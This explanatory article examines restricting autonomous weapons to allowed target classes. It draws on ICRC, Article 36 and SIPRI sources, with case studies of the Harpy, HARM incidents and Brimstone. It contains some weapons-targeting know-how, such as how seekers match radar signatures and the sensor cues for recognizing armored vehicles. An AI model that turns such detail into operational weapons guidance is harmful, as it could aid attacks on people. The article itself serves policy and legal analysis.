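# Limiting autonomous weapons to listed classes of target, such as radars and armored vehicles

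## What it means to limit a weapon to a class of target

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after activation, without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. Such weapons are not new. The ICRC's examples include mines, guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, systems that protect tanks against rockets, and some loitering munitions, which are expendable armed drones that can wait over an area before they attack. One way to restrain such a weapon is to specify in advance which types of object it may attack, such as radars and tanks, and rule out everything else.

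Militaries already come close to limiting autonomous weapons to classes of target. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the large exception. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armed forces widen the range of targets and invest in loitering munitions for attack. One reason to loosen them comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. If the link drops in the last seconds, the attack often fails. A drone that can finish the attack on its own avoids this problem. The least autonomous of these drones only keeps following a vehicle that the pilot has already marked. The next step is a drone that flies into the jammed area and searches for a vehicle itself,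 which requires someone to decide beforehand which vehicles it may attack.

### One engagement, step by step

Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019) describes all these weapons as a sequence of sensor, analysis and force. It was published by Article 36, a British organization that works for public scrutiny of weapons. In an invented example, a commander activates a loitering munition to search a ten-kilometer strip of ground for forty minutes. From then on, the weapon can strike without anyone having looked at what its sensors detect. It flies a search pattern until a sensor detects an object, perhaps as a warm patch against cooler ground. Software compares the sensor data with a target profile, which is the sensor pattern (shape, heat, radar return, emission) that triggers an attack. Because perfect matches are rare, the designers have set a threshold for how close the match must be. If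 the match meets the threshold, the weapon attacks. Otherwise it keeps searching until it has struck something or its time has run out.

In newer weapons, the comparison is made by a recognizer, software that assigns a sensed object to a class and is today usually a trained neural network. The recognizer gives object *x* a score *s(x, c)* between 0 and 1 for each class *c*, and the weapon attacks *x* if *s(x, c)* ≥ *t* for at least one permitted class, where *t* is a set threshold. If *t* is 0.9, the weapon attacks an object that scores 0.93 as "tank" but not one that scores 0.7. Raising *t* makes the weapon miss more real tanks but attack fewer objects that it mistakes for tanks.

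A pressure mine does all of this without a computer. A plate serves as the sensor, a spring does the analysis, and the threshold is the weight needed to compress the spring. Article 36 gives typical thresholds of 10 kilograms for mines meant for people and 150 kilograms for mines meant for vehicles.

The American military first automated separate functions, such as tracking a target, ranking several targets or guiding a munition in its last seconds, and eventually fielded weapons that combine them, according to CNAS (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The user of such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that a commander has to judge at the moment of activation whether every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any point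 in its running time, would be lawful. Paul Scharre, in a passage from his book on autonomous weapons that CNAS (2018) reproduces, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes in on radars. The person who launches it decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and period, but the Harpy determines which radar it attacks.

### Class, profile and list

A target class is a kind of object, such as "tank" or "air-defense radar", rather than a particular tank or radar. The allowed list, or whitelist, is the set of target classes that a weapon may engage autonomously, and anything outside those classes is off limits by default. People write the list in words, but the weapon responds to target profiles, which Article 36 stresses are always approximations of what their designers had in mind.

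How closely a weapon's target profile matches its intended targets varies enormously. An anti-personnel mine is intended for enemy soldiers, but its profile covers anyone and anything above the trigger weight, including civilians, animals and cars. At the other extreme, a weapon tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships would respond to little else. Article 36 also discusses an intermediate case, a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general. A commander may want to use it against armored vehicles, but delivery vans have warm engines too. Testing it only on armored vehicles would show that it detects them, but not whether it also responds to vans. Article 36 therefore wants testers to find out what else fits the profile and commanders to know the results.

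When a weapon uses machine learning to recognize targets, people may be unable to find out which features of an object it responds to, and the objects that fool it may look nothing like the target to a person. Putting "tank" on a list of allowed targets therefore limits the weapon to tanks only as far as the profile it uses to recognize them matches actual tanks.

### What an allowed list is not

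If a pilot marks a vehicle and the missile follows it, a human has chosen that vehicle, and the ICRC does not class the missile as autonomous merely because it can lock on. Article 36 distinguishes applying force to a "where and when" from applying it to a "what". A list of allowed targets specifies only the "what". A commander who uses a weapon limited to tanks in an area with eleven of them has accepted an attack on any of them, including one whose crew is climbing out to surrender.

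Limits on target class usually come with separate limits on area, duration and number of attacks. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) groups restrictions on the type of target with restrictions on time, space and effects, as ways of setting the weapon's parameters. It separates these from control of the surroundings, such as excluding civilians, and from human supervision while the weapon runs.

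A made-up example shows why one kind of limit cannot replace another. Suppose the engine-heat weapon searches an area with five armored vehicles and forty-five civilian trucks and strikes the first engine it detects. If every engine is equally likely to be detected first, the chance of hitting a military vehicle is one in ten. Halving the area does not change that chance if the traffic is evenly mixed. Allowing only one attack limits the loss to one vehicle but does not change the chance either. The chance does improve if the profile fits armored vehicles and not trucks, or if there are fewer trucks on the road. A good profile still depends on the other limits, because it will eventually match something by accident. A false engagement, meaning an attack on an object that belongs to no listed class, becomes more likely the longer the weapon runs and the more attacks it is allowed.

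The most important comparison is with a list of forbidden objects, which leaves the weapon free to attack anything its drafters forgot to include. One speaker at an expert meeting, summarized in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), mentioned programming that lets a machine do anything "except x, y, and z". Applied to targets, that might mean the weapon may attack any vehicle except ambulances, buses, cars and tractors. If a truck with a well-drilling rig drives into the area, the weapon may attack it and kill the drillers, because nobody thought to list drilling rigs. Under an allowed list of tanks and air-defense radars, the weapon must leave the truck alone because drilling rigs are not listed. If the drafters of an allowed list forget something, the attacker loses a target.

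The law presumes that an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. Article 36 objects that giving weapons profiles of protected things to avoid erodes this presumption and leaves civilians to identify themselves as civilians. The usual example is a weapon that holds its fire when it detects an ambulance. Many types of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are harder to see in some conditions. Article 36 is less concerned about a ship's missile defense that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, as long as nobody uses the feature to justify running the system longer or with less oversight. It also suggests that, as a precaution, operators should not assume such an exclusion will work when they estimate the expected civilian harm.

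Exclusion by default requires software that can return "none of these". A recognizer that must always pick one of the classes it knows will put the drilling rig into the nearest one, and may well classify a truck with a long mast on its back as a rocket launcher. The threshold prevents this only if unfamiliar objects reliably get low scores, which is hard to guarantee for objects that never appeared in training.

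### Limits in the sensor and limits in the software

Designers can limit a weapon to a class of target through its sensor or its software. Article 36 speaks of the sensor's "language": a weapon whose only sensor is a pressure plate can register only weight, however it is programmed. Likewise, a weapon that homes only on radar emissions cannot detect a parked bus, because the bus emits no radar signal. A camera records the bus, a tank and the playground behind them, so the software has to set the limit. A recognizer labels what the camera has recorded, and a further rule permits attack only on objects with certain labels.

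A limit in the sensor is robust but crude. It fixes the physical signal to which a weapon can respond, but things outside the intended class can produce the same signal. A farmer can set off a pressure plate just as a soldier can, and a civilian radar also emits radio energy. A limit in the software can be much finer, and could in principle separate one model of tank from another, but it depends on the recognizer being right every time and is easier to change. An engineer would have to build a different weapon to make a pressure mine select trucks by their appearance, whereas a technician can add "truck" to a software list by editing a file. Retraining the recognizer can also change what the weapon attacks, even if the list stays the same.

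Article 36 would prohibit target profiles that change while a weapon is in operation, because the commander would have made the legal judgment about a different weapon from the one that strikes. It accepts changes between uses, as long as the new profiles are approved for that weapon and the commander understands them.

### Canning's proposal

The idea of limiting autonomous weapons by kind of target owes much to John Canning, a chief engineer at the U.S. Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. In September 2003 the center invited Navy and Department of Defense lawyers to discuss what it would take to build armed machines that decide for themselves when to fire. In *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, Canning (2009) called it a historic meeting between lawyers and engineers; the hosts had expected the law to be a major obstacle.

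In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from about 2006, Canning complained that the military kept an operator "welded" to each armed unmanned system to avoid killing someone by accident. This made costs too high and performance too poor for anyone who wanted large numbers of them. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and to "let men target men". Armed machines would identify and destroy the enemy's weapons on their own. Where it was necessary to attack people, a human operator would take control remotely, using a "Dial-a-Level" setting to switch the machine between the two modes. Canning acknowledged that ruling out autonomous attacks on people was stricter than the law, which allows attacks on people as well as things, provided they are military objectives.

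The obvious objection is that most military machines have people in them. Maya Brehm's *Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019) cites the ICRC's point that weapons directed at objects can kill the people inside buildings, vehicles, ships and aircraft, and people nearby. Canning had conceded that people might still die, but as a secondary consequence of an attack on the weapon. His precedents include a Tomahawk missile that searched for ships, the CAPTOR mine, which launched a torpedo at submarines and ignored surface vessels, and the Phalanx gun, designed to engage aircraft as well as missiles. These examples show that navies had long accepted automatic attacks on objects, but the objects included vessels and aircraft with people aboard.

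Canning replied that the enemy would have a choice. The machine would warn the crew that it was about to destroy their weapon, or drive them off with non-lethal means, and those who left would live. That is conceivable for the crew of an artillery piece, but not for the crew of a submerged submarine, who would have nowhere to go.

The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) described two problems with such a limit. Air-defense radar would have trouble telling a crewed jet from a missile, so the rule of asking a human first might be unworkable when there are only seconds to respond. Canning's class of "weapons" also had no lower limit, so it could include a rifle. His slides quoted a military lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, as saying that in many situations it makes no legal difference whether one targets the gun or the person holding it. A robot could then target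 an AK-47 without asking a human and treat its owner as collateral damage.

That second criticism is more damaging, but it applies to the breadth of Canning's class, not to the idea of limiting a weapon by class. A weapon with rifles on its allowed list will in practice target people, because rifles in use are mostly held by people. A weapon limited to air-defense radars can also kill the operators, but it can't follow them when they walk away from the radar.

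## Weapons that home only on radar emissions

Of the autonomous weapons in service, anti-radiation weapons probably come closest to a strict limit on target class. They are missiles or loitering munitions that follow a radio signal back to its source, usually a radar. Air forces use them mainly against the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Such a weapon cannot select an object that emits no radio signal, even if its software malfunctions. But it can follow the signal of a radar that its user never meant to attack, or lose the signal and come down somewhere else.

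### How the weapon recognizes a radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The seeker, the sensor in the nose of an anti-radiation weapon, only receives. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that seekers that transmit are more accurate but weigh more, often have a shorter range and are easier to detect. An anti-radiation weapon avoids these drawbacks because its target supplies the signal.

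Radars differ in frequency, pulse timing (the length of each pulse and the time between pulses) and scan pattern (how the beam moves). An airport radar's antenna turns steadily, so a stationary receiver picks up a burst of pulses every few seconds. A radar that guides a missile has to keep returning its beam to the aircraft it is tracking, and may hold it there.

These features are clues to what a radar is for. Radio waves travel about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the echo from an aircraft 300 kilometers away arrives after two milliseconds. A simple radar built for that range has to wait at least that long between pulses, or it could confuse the echo of one pulse with that of the next. A boat's navigation radar detects much closer objects, so it can send pulses more often.

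The weapon compares its measurements with a library of stored signals. In a busy area, the pulses of many radars arrive mixed together, so software must first sort them by source. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting said that loitering munitions in general search using pre-programmed target signatures. In an anti-radiation weapon, these signatures are the target profiles, and a list entry such as "air-defense radar" becomes a set of frequencies, intervals and scan times.

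Suppose, with invented numbers, that the library describes a radar with a frequency of 3.00 gigahertz, a pulse interval of 2.0 milliseconds and an antenna that turns once every 10 seconds. The designers allow deviations of up to 0.05 gigahertz, 0.1 milliseconds and 1 second. A signal at 3.02 gigahertz, with a pulse interval of 2.05 milliseconds and a rotation time of 10.4 seconds, passes all three tests. A ship's navigation radar at 3.05 gigahertz, with a pulse interval of 1.0 millisecond and a rotation time of 2.5 seconds, passes only the frequency test, so the weapon ignores it.

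Real military radars are harder to identify. Many change their frequency and pulse interval to resist jamming, and some steer the beam electronically instead of turning the antenna. A designer who doesn't want the weapon to miss them has to accept a wider range of signals. If the weapon in the example accepts anything from 2.7 to 3.3 gigahertz with an interval between 0.8 and 2.5 milliseconds, and no longer checks the scan, it also accepts the ship's radar. The sensor still rules out everything that does not transmit, but which transmitters it accepts depends on the library and its tolerances. Both are software, and armed forces update their libraries as enemy radars change.

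Once a signal matches, the seeker measures its direction, typically by comparing what several small antennas receive. The weapon then steers toward the source, which does not require measuring the distance. As long as the radar keeps transmitting, the weapon can correct its course until it hits.

### Harpy

The best-known weapon that does all this without an operator is the Harpy. According to SIPRI, Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces had combined anti-radiation missiles with decoy drones against air defenses. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises it as "fully autonomous" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). The brochure also claims more than forty years of operational experience in the field, which would put the Harpy in service by 1985. That claim is probably somewhat exaggerated, since SIPRI dates the development of the first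 loitering weapons to the late 1980s and early 1990s.

In SIPRI's description of an attack, the munition uses satellite navigation or a programmed route to fly to an area that its users have set in advance. There it switches on its seeker and searches. If it detects several radars, programmed rules can determine which one it attacks, and if it finds no high-priority radar, it moves on to secondary targets. It then dives onto its target and explodes. Most loitering munitions that find no target destroy themselves.

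A commander who launches the weapon has to be as willing to accept an attack on the last radar type in the ranking as on the first. For example, a commander may want to destroy one long-range radar and add two lesser types as alternatives. If the long-range radar does not transmit during the flight, the weapon will attack one of the alternatives, perhaps hours later and many kilometers away.

IAI advertises that users can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. This is useful against mobile air defenses, whose crews move the radar after using it. It also makes the commander's legal task harder, because a commander who does not know where the radar is cannot know what is near it. The seeker cannot supply this information, since a radar's pulses match the same library entry whether it is in an empty field or next to an apartment block.

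Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering weapons that could attack without an operator, but canceled them before they entered service. SIPRI attributes the cancellations to cost and technical problems, but also to controversy over autonomous targeting. The U.S. Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. In 2017, SIPRI's dataset contained only four operational loitering weapons that could find and attack targets entirely on their own after launch, all of them Israeli.

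That reluctance may have faded. According to OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents and hazards, the American company Palladyne AI has agreed with IAI to make and market the Harpy and two related weapons for the U.S. military, though this does not mean the military has ordered them. Palladyne AI's product page, *HARPY*, repeats the description "fully autonomous".

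### Harop and Mini Harpy

The Harop looks like the Harpy but relies on an operator's judgment to keep it from attacking the wrong objects. The operator sits at a remote control station and watches images from the Harop's camera, which detects visible light and heat. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* describes the Harop as a larger, improved Harpy whose operator selects targets over a satellite link while it circles. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) says the operator can call off the attack and lists tanks, command posts, supply depots, air-defense systems and uncrewed boats as targets. The Harop can attack these even when they transmit nothing, so it can hit far more kinds of object than the Harpy.

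SIPRI says the Harop has a second, fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defenses, in which it works much like an anti-radiation missile. IAI's current brochure mentions only the camera and a human in the loop. SIPRI may have described an earlier version or an option that IAI does not advertise. A buyer or an inspector would have to know which, because the same airframe could switch between remote and autonomous operation from one flight to the next.

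IAI's Mini Harpy carries both a sensor that homes on radar emissions and a camera. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that it weighs 45 kilograms and carries a charge of about 8 kilograms, and quotes IAI as saying that operators can stop an attack at any stage. In *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI advertises that the weapon can strike "emitting and non-emitting targets" and automatically search for and engage stationary and moving targets "of all types". The company's product page describes the weapon as both fully autonomous and operator-controlled. IAI does not say whether the autonomous mode covers targets that the camera finds or only radars.

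For a limit on target class, what the weapon's sensors can detect matters most. The Harpy's sensor rules out an attack on a truck that emits no radar signals, whereas only a software setting or an operator keeps a Mini Harpy from attacking one. A state's promise to use "Harpy-type weapons" only against radars would therefore be much weaker for the newer Mini Harpy, despite the similar name.

Most other makers say that a person makes the final decision to strike. Watts and Bode, who study military autonomy, gathered technical details on 24 loitering munitions for *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023). The accompanying report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, finds that makers present many of these weapons as requiring an operator to authorize each strike. It contrasts them with the Harpy, which commentators often describe as an autonomous weapon, and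 describes a trend toward more autonomy in targeting.

### HARM and other fired missiles

The American AGM-88 HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) homes on radars as the Harpy does, but it cannot loiter. A fighter aircraft carries it close to the target, and after launch it flies for a few minutes at most. Usually, the aircraft's receivers have already detected a particular radar, often because that radar has begun to track the aircraft, and the pilot selects it as the target before firing.

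The HARM and the Harpy differ partly in degree. Aircrews can also fire a HARM toward a place where they expect a radar to start transmitting during the missile's flight. Used this way, it resembles a Harpy with a very short search. At the 2016 meeting of the ICRC, the speaker on missiles argued that the more freedom a weapon has in space and time, the harder it is to predict what it will do. A pilot who fires a HARM at a radar 40 kilometers ahead can make a reasonable guess about what will be transmitting there for the next two minutes. A similar guess about a large area over several hours is much less reliable. SIPRI gives the endurance of a newer Harpy model as nine hours.

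### Use in combat

Most public accounts of this family of loitering munitions in combat concern the Harop. SIPRI reports that Azerbaijan used it in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian military targets, among them air-defense systems, artillery, a runway and a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI cites an Azerbaijani defense website, so this is one side's account. The operators reportedly kept control of the attacks. The change of sensor made the attack on the bus possible, since a weapon that only receives radar signals could not have singled it out.

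Azerbaijan used Harops again in the war of 2020, including against Armenian air defenses. In May 2025 India's government said its forces had struck air-defense radars in Pakistan, and Pakistan's military claimed to have shot down 25 Indian Harops. Neither claim is an independent count of hits and misses. In August 2022 the United States confirmed that it had given anti-radiation missiles to Ukraine, whose pilots fire HARMs from Soviet-built jets.

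There is little evidence of how well the Harpy performs in combat. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat", but its brochure gives no battle, date or number of radars. IAI makes the same claim, word for word, for the Harop. Much of what outsiders know about how homing on radar goes wrong therefore comes from missiles that pilots fired.

### Friendly radars and silent radars

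A signal that matches an entry in the weapon's library is good evidence that a transmitter of that type is switched on in the direction the signal came from. However, a decoy transmitter may copy the signal. Even if the radar is real, its signal does not show who owns it.

On March 24, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, the radar of a U.S. Patriot air-defense battery locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the battery was preparing to fire a missile. The pilot fired first, launching an AGM-88 that damaged the battery's radar, as U.S. Central Command confirmed in an Associated Press report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. Nobody was hurt. An American official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that the radar had stood some distance from the main battery.

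The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, confirmed the main facts of this account in a public summary of its inquiry into the Patriot. It counted three friendly-fire incidents involving the system. In one, a U.S. aircraft fired on a Patriot battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". In the other two, Patriots shot down allied aircraft, killing three crew members.

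The board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it identified general shortcomings. The electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, and air-defense units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Both problems plausibly contributed to the F-16 incident, because a battery that cannot recognize a friendly aircraft may lock on to it, and a pilot who does not know where the friendly batteries are may take the lock for an enemy's. Patriots also endangered friendly aircraft. They had the task of defending themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and in one of the shootdowns the system had classified an allied aircraft as such a missile.

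The strike would have complied with a class limit, although it hit the attacker's own side. The Patriot's radar was an air-defense radar being used to prepare an attack, and it differed from an enemy radar only in ownership. The Defense Science Board put the Patriot deployment at up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four allied countries. A list that permitted attacks on "air-defense radars" would have covered the radars of all these units.

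A narrower library helps if the two sides use different equipment. Iraq did not have the Patriot, so a weapon whose library held only Iraq's radar types should have ignored the battery near Najaf. In Ukraine this would often fail, because both sides use Soviet-designed systems such as the S-300. The remaining safeguard is to keep the weapon away from friendly radars, which requires its users to know where those radars are. The F-16 pilot apparently did not know. *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, from the journalist's newsletter Trench Art, reports that the Air Force insisted on this, but also quotes another F-16 pilot who was glad that one fewer radar could now target them.

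A radar crew can also switch off its radar. During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in April 1999, a Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO jet near the Bulgarian border, and the jet fired a HARM in self-defense. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* quotes NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, as saying that the missile strayed after the radar had been switched off. It destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, about five kilometers from the center. The house was empty and nobody was injured, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*. Analysts speculated in the paper that the Yugoslavs might have provoked the shot near the border on purpose and then switched off the radar.

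NATO apologized and promised a review. Bulgaria's interior minister wanted to sue the pilot, and the Bulgarian government planned to mark the western border with lights to help allied pilots find their way. The lights would not have helped a missile that had lost its signal. The British government told Parliament that six missiles had fallen on Bulgarian territory by June, five of them fired in error by NATO aircraft (Hansard, 1999). None had injured anyone. The government did not say how many were anti-radiation missiles, so only the one near Sofia can safely count as a failure of this kind.

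The house in Sofia belonged to no target class, but the missile hit it because it still had fuel and speed when the radar signal stopped. No recognizer had mistaken the house for a radar, and the missile had not selected a new target. Even a perfect library of target signatures would not have prevented this. Restricting where pilots may fire such missiles would have helped, for instance by ruling out shots toward a nearby border.

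Later anti-radiation missiles can store a radar's estimated position and continue toward it after the signal stops, and some carry a small radar of their own for the last part of the flight. These features make switching off the radar a less effective defense and make the missile less likely to stray. They also weaken the limit to radar targets, because a missile that flies to a stored position will hit whatever is there. If the radar was mounted on a truck that has since left, the missile may hit an empty road or another vehicle. A loitering munition could in principle break off its dive and wait for the radar to come back on, which would preserve the limit but lengthen the search.

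### Air traffic, weather and shipping

The ICRC describes current practice as attacks on military radars, but a seeker cannot measure whether a radar is military. It measures signal properties that follow from the radar's function, and physical constraints tend to make the signals of civilian and military radars similar when they do the same job.

Air traffic control radars are the most difficult case on land. A radar searching for airliners 300 kilometers away and one searching for bombers at the same distance must wait equally long for the echo, and both must sweep the whole sky. Manufacturers may sell the same model to a civil authority and an air force. With a detailed library, a weapon can often distinguish one model from another, but not a civilian from a military user of the same model. Civil controllers and military identification systems also use the same frequency, 1,030 megahertz,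 to query aircraft for their identity, though they code the pulses differently.

One radar can also serve both civilian and military users. In the United States, the aviation authority and the Air Force share data from long-range radars. In a war, a country that has lost its military surveillance radars might connect its air-defense command to the radar at a civil airport. That could make the airport radar a lawful target, but its signal would not change. This fits the ICRC's view that generalized target profiles are poorly suited to objects that become military only through their use, because their status depends on context. A commander with good intelligence could still order a strike on that particular radar, but putting its type on the list would expose every other airport with the same equipment to attack.

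Weather radars are easier to exclude. They measure rain and wind, typically by sweeping the sky at a series of angles over several minutes, and do not need to track individual aircraft. A weapon that observes the scan for long enough should be able to distinguish a weather radar from one that guides missiles. Frequency is less helpful, since some weather radars operate close to the frequencies of air traffic and military radars. Ownership is mixed here too. The U.S. Air Force is a partner in the national weather-radar network, and pilots on combat missions need forecasts. An attacker could argue that destroying such a radar weakens the enemy, but there would be good reason to leave weather radars off a target list meant to protect civilians.

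Radar emissions are least useful for telling military targets from civilian ones at sea, because ferries, tankers and many fishing boats use navigation radar, and warships often carry the same commercial models. A warship may switch off its military radars and leave only its navigation radar running, partly so that listeners take it for a merchant vessel. Including navigation radar on the list of allowed targets could therefore lead the weapon to attack a ferry, but excluding it would let a warship using this tactic pass without being attacked.

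These cases are a reason to use short lists of specific military models instead of a broad entry such as "radar". Radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles make the best entries, since no airport or harbor needs to track one aircraft closely enough to hit it. Such a list excludes early-warning radars that resemble civil ones and warships that sail with only a navigation radar on, so weapons could not attack them autonomously. An armed force that wants to include them can have an operator check each target, or add a camera to tell a frigate from a ferry. With a camera, however, the limit depends on how well the weapon's software recognizes ships.

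## Weapons that recognize armored vehicles

A parked tank with its radios off emits no radio signal for an anti-radiation weapon to follow. A weapon has to find it by its heat, its shape or the radio waves it reflects, all of which trucks, buses and tractors have too. From the 1980s, engineers tried to distinguish armored vehicles from other vehicles using fixed rules about how they appear to a sensor. Many of the drones now flying in Ukraine instead use neural networks, which learn their criteria from labeled images.

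### Heat, height and metal

The simplest fixed-rule designs are sensor-fuzed munitions, small charges that scan the ground as they fall and fire only if they detect a vehicle. Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, describes the Damocles, which Britain considered as a replacement for its cluster bombs. A container glides to the target area and releases its charges. Each charge hangs from a parachute and spins so that its heat sensor sweeps the ground. When the sensor detects a vehicle, the charge fires a metal slug into the roof, where the armor is thin.

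Heat alone is poor evidence, since a campfire or a burning wreck is also warm, so other designs require several cues together. The American SADARM, another candidate that Think Defence describes, added a millimeter-wave radar to the heat sensor. The German SMArt 155, an artillery shell with two such charges, uses a similar combination. Even when its radar is not transmitting, its radio receiver can help distinguish metal from bare ground, because the ground gives off faint radio energy according to its temperature, while metal mostly reflects the cold sky. A tank with a warm engine therefore registers as warm on the heat sensor and cold on the radio receiver, but a campfire does not. The Swedish-French BONUS shell uses a laser to measure height, which distinguishes a vehicle from a flat patch of hot ground. The charges of the American BLU-108 also pair a heat sensor with a laser.

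A simplified rule, with invented limits, might permit an attack on anything warm, metallic, 1.5 to 3.5 meters high and 5 to 9 meters long. A tank satisfies this rule, and so does a delivery truck 7 meters long and 3 meters high if its engine has been running. A 12-meter bus is too long. Lowering the height limit to 2.6 meters would exclude the truck, but also infantry fighting vehicles that stand almost 3 meters high. The rule is better at separating vehicles from fires than armored vehicles from trucks. One advantage is that people wrote the rule, so a reviewer with access to the limits can work out which civilian vehicles satisfy them.

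These munitions also search very little ground. According to its makers, each BONUS charge searches an area of up to 32,000 square meters, a circle about 200 meters across, and the search lasts only seconds. Gunners normally fire such shells at a place where somebody has just reported armor. The recognition rule therefore has to distinguish the vehicle only from other things in that circle, not from everything on the roads of a whole district.

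### Brimstone

The British Brimstone missile searches much farther from the aircraft that launches it. It grew out of plans to stop Soviet tank columns in Europe. When Britain reissued the requirement in 1992, it asked for a completely autonomous weapon that could defeat all known armor by day or night, according to Think Defence. The Royal Air Force (RAF) chose Brimstone in 1996 because crews could fire it from a distance and turn away before air defenses reached them.

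*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, describes how the missile works. Before launch, the crew enters the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, and the distance at which the missile destroys itself. The missile flies to the start point with its search switched off, so a crew can send it over friendly troops. It then scans the ground with a 94-gigahertz radar, which has a wavelength of about three millimeters. The beam sweeps from side to side as the missile flies forward, covering a strip of ground. Software detects and classifies objects in that strip during the flight.

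The radar changes its frequency continuously, so the transmitter is on a different frequency by the time an echo returns, and the size of the difference gives the distance. A wider range of frequencies gives finer detail. A sweep of 500 megahertz, for example, separates reflections about 30 centimeters apart. At that resolution a tank appears as a pattern of reflections from its turret, hull and tracks rather than a single bright spot, and a truck produces a different pattern. Think Defence says the system could tell a main battle tank from a truck. Mulholland named four kinds of target, which are in effect an allowed list: main battle tanks, armored personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defense vehicles.

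In one attack mode, a crew fires three or six missiles at a column of vehicles, and each missile selects a different target by the target's place in the column, so that they do not all hit the same tank. If the software counts a civilian truck as armor, the missile assigned to that place will attack the truck, and the missiles assigned to later places will shift their aim by one vehicle.

Mulholland reported that 21 of 22 missiles hit in the RAF's 2005 trials. Think Defence reports 30 hits in 31 firings in California that year, against tanks, self-propelled guns and personnel carriers. The two counts may cover different sets of firings. Both measure how often the missile hits armor, but not whether it would avoid hitting a bus.

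The RAF was already planning to widen the list of targets. Sea trials had confirmed that the seeker could track small boats such as Boston Whalers and Zodiacs, and Mulholland expected new software for sea targets, urban environments and man-made structures. Boston Whalers are also common leisure boats. The radar would have stayed the same, but the new software would have added target classes that include far more civilian objects.

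### Why Britain wanted an operator to mark the target

When Brimstone entered service in 2005, British aircraft were already fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who had no tank columns. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the missile's radar seeker and "fire-and-forget" use had posed a problem for planners since its introduction. In 2007 the RAF asked for a second seeker, according to the American think tank CSIS. The new seeker homes in on the reflection of a laser beam that a person keeps pointed at the target. Alenia Marconi, the company then responsible for Brimstone, had suggested a laser-guided version in 2000, but the Ministry of Defence did not take it up.

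British officials gave two reasons for the change. The first was that the RAF wanted to attack other kinds of target. The chief of the air staff, Sir Glenn Torpy, spoke of more capability against "the targets we're up against at the moment". Flight Lieutenant James Heeps, who flew on the first operational sortie in December 2008, said the aircraft could now engage any likely target, including people, buildings and fast-moving vehicles. The second was the risk to bystanders. In *RAF weapon Aircraftmen arm up, safe Tornado for success*, an article on an official U.S. Air Force website, Eidson quotes the British armament sergeant Paul Day as saying the new missile could engage smaller and faster targets and reduced the chance of collateral damage.

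The stronger claim, that the rules of engagement barred the radar version, comes from the maker and the trade press. MBDA, the European missile company that took over Brimstone, advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement" in its *Brimstone 18* (2018). A later FlightGlobal report calls the original seeker incompatible with those rules. The rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact, according to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*.

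Defense Media Network gives the example of a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents, which look much the same to the radar. The original software should have ignored both, because neither is armored. The problem arises when an air force wants to attack the pickup. It would then have to add pickups to the allowed list, and no radar can distinguish an insurgent's pickup from a farmer's of the same model. The original list was too narrow for the war Britain was fighting, and a list wide enough for it would have covered civilian vehicles. A person who watched the vehicle and marked it could at least judge who was in it.

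Britain added a role for the operator but kept the autonomous mode. Both the 2018 brochure and MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) list three modes: laser guidance for stationary targets that reflect little radar energy, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. Crews used this flexibility in Libya in 2011. A study by the research organization RAND, quoted by MBDA, describes a laser-guided Brimstone that destroyed a tank in a narrow alley without damaging the buildings around it. That September, a salvo destroyed eight armored vehicles, according to Think Defence.

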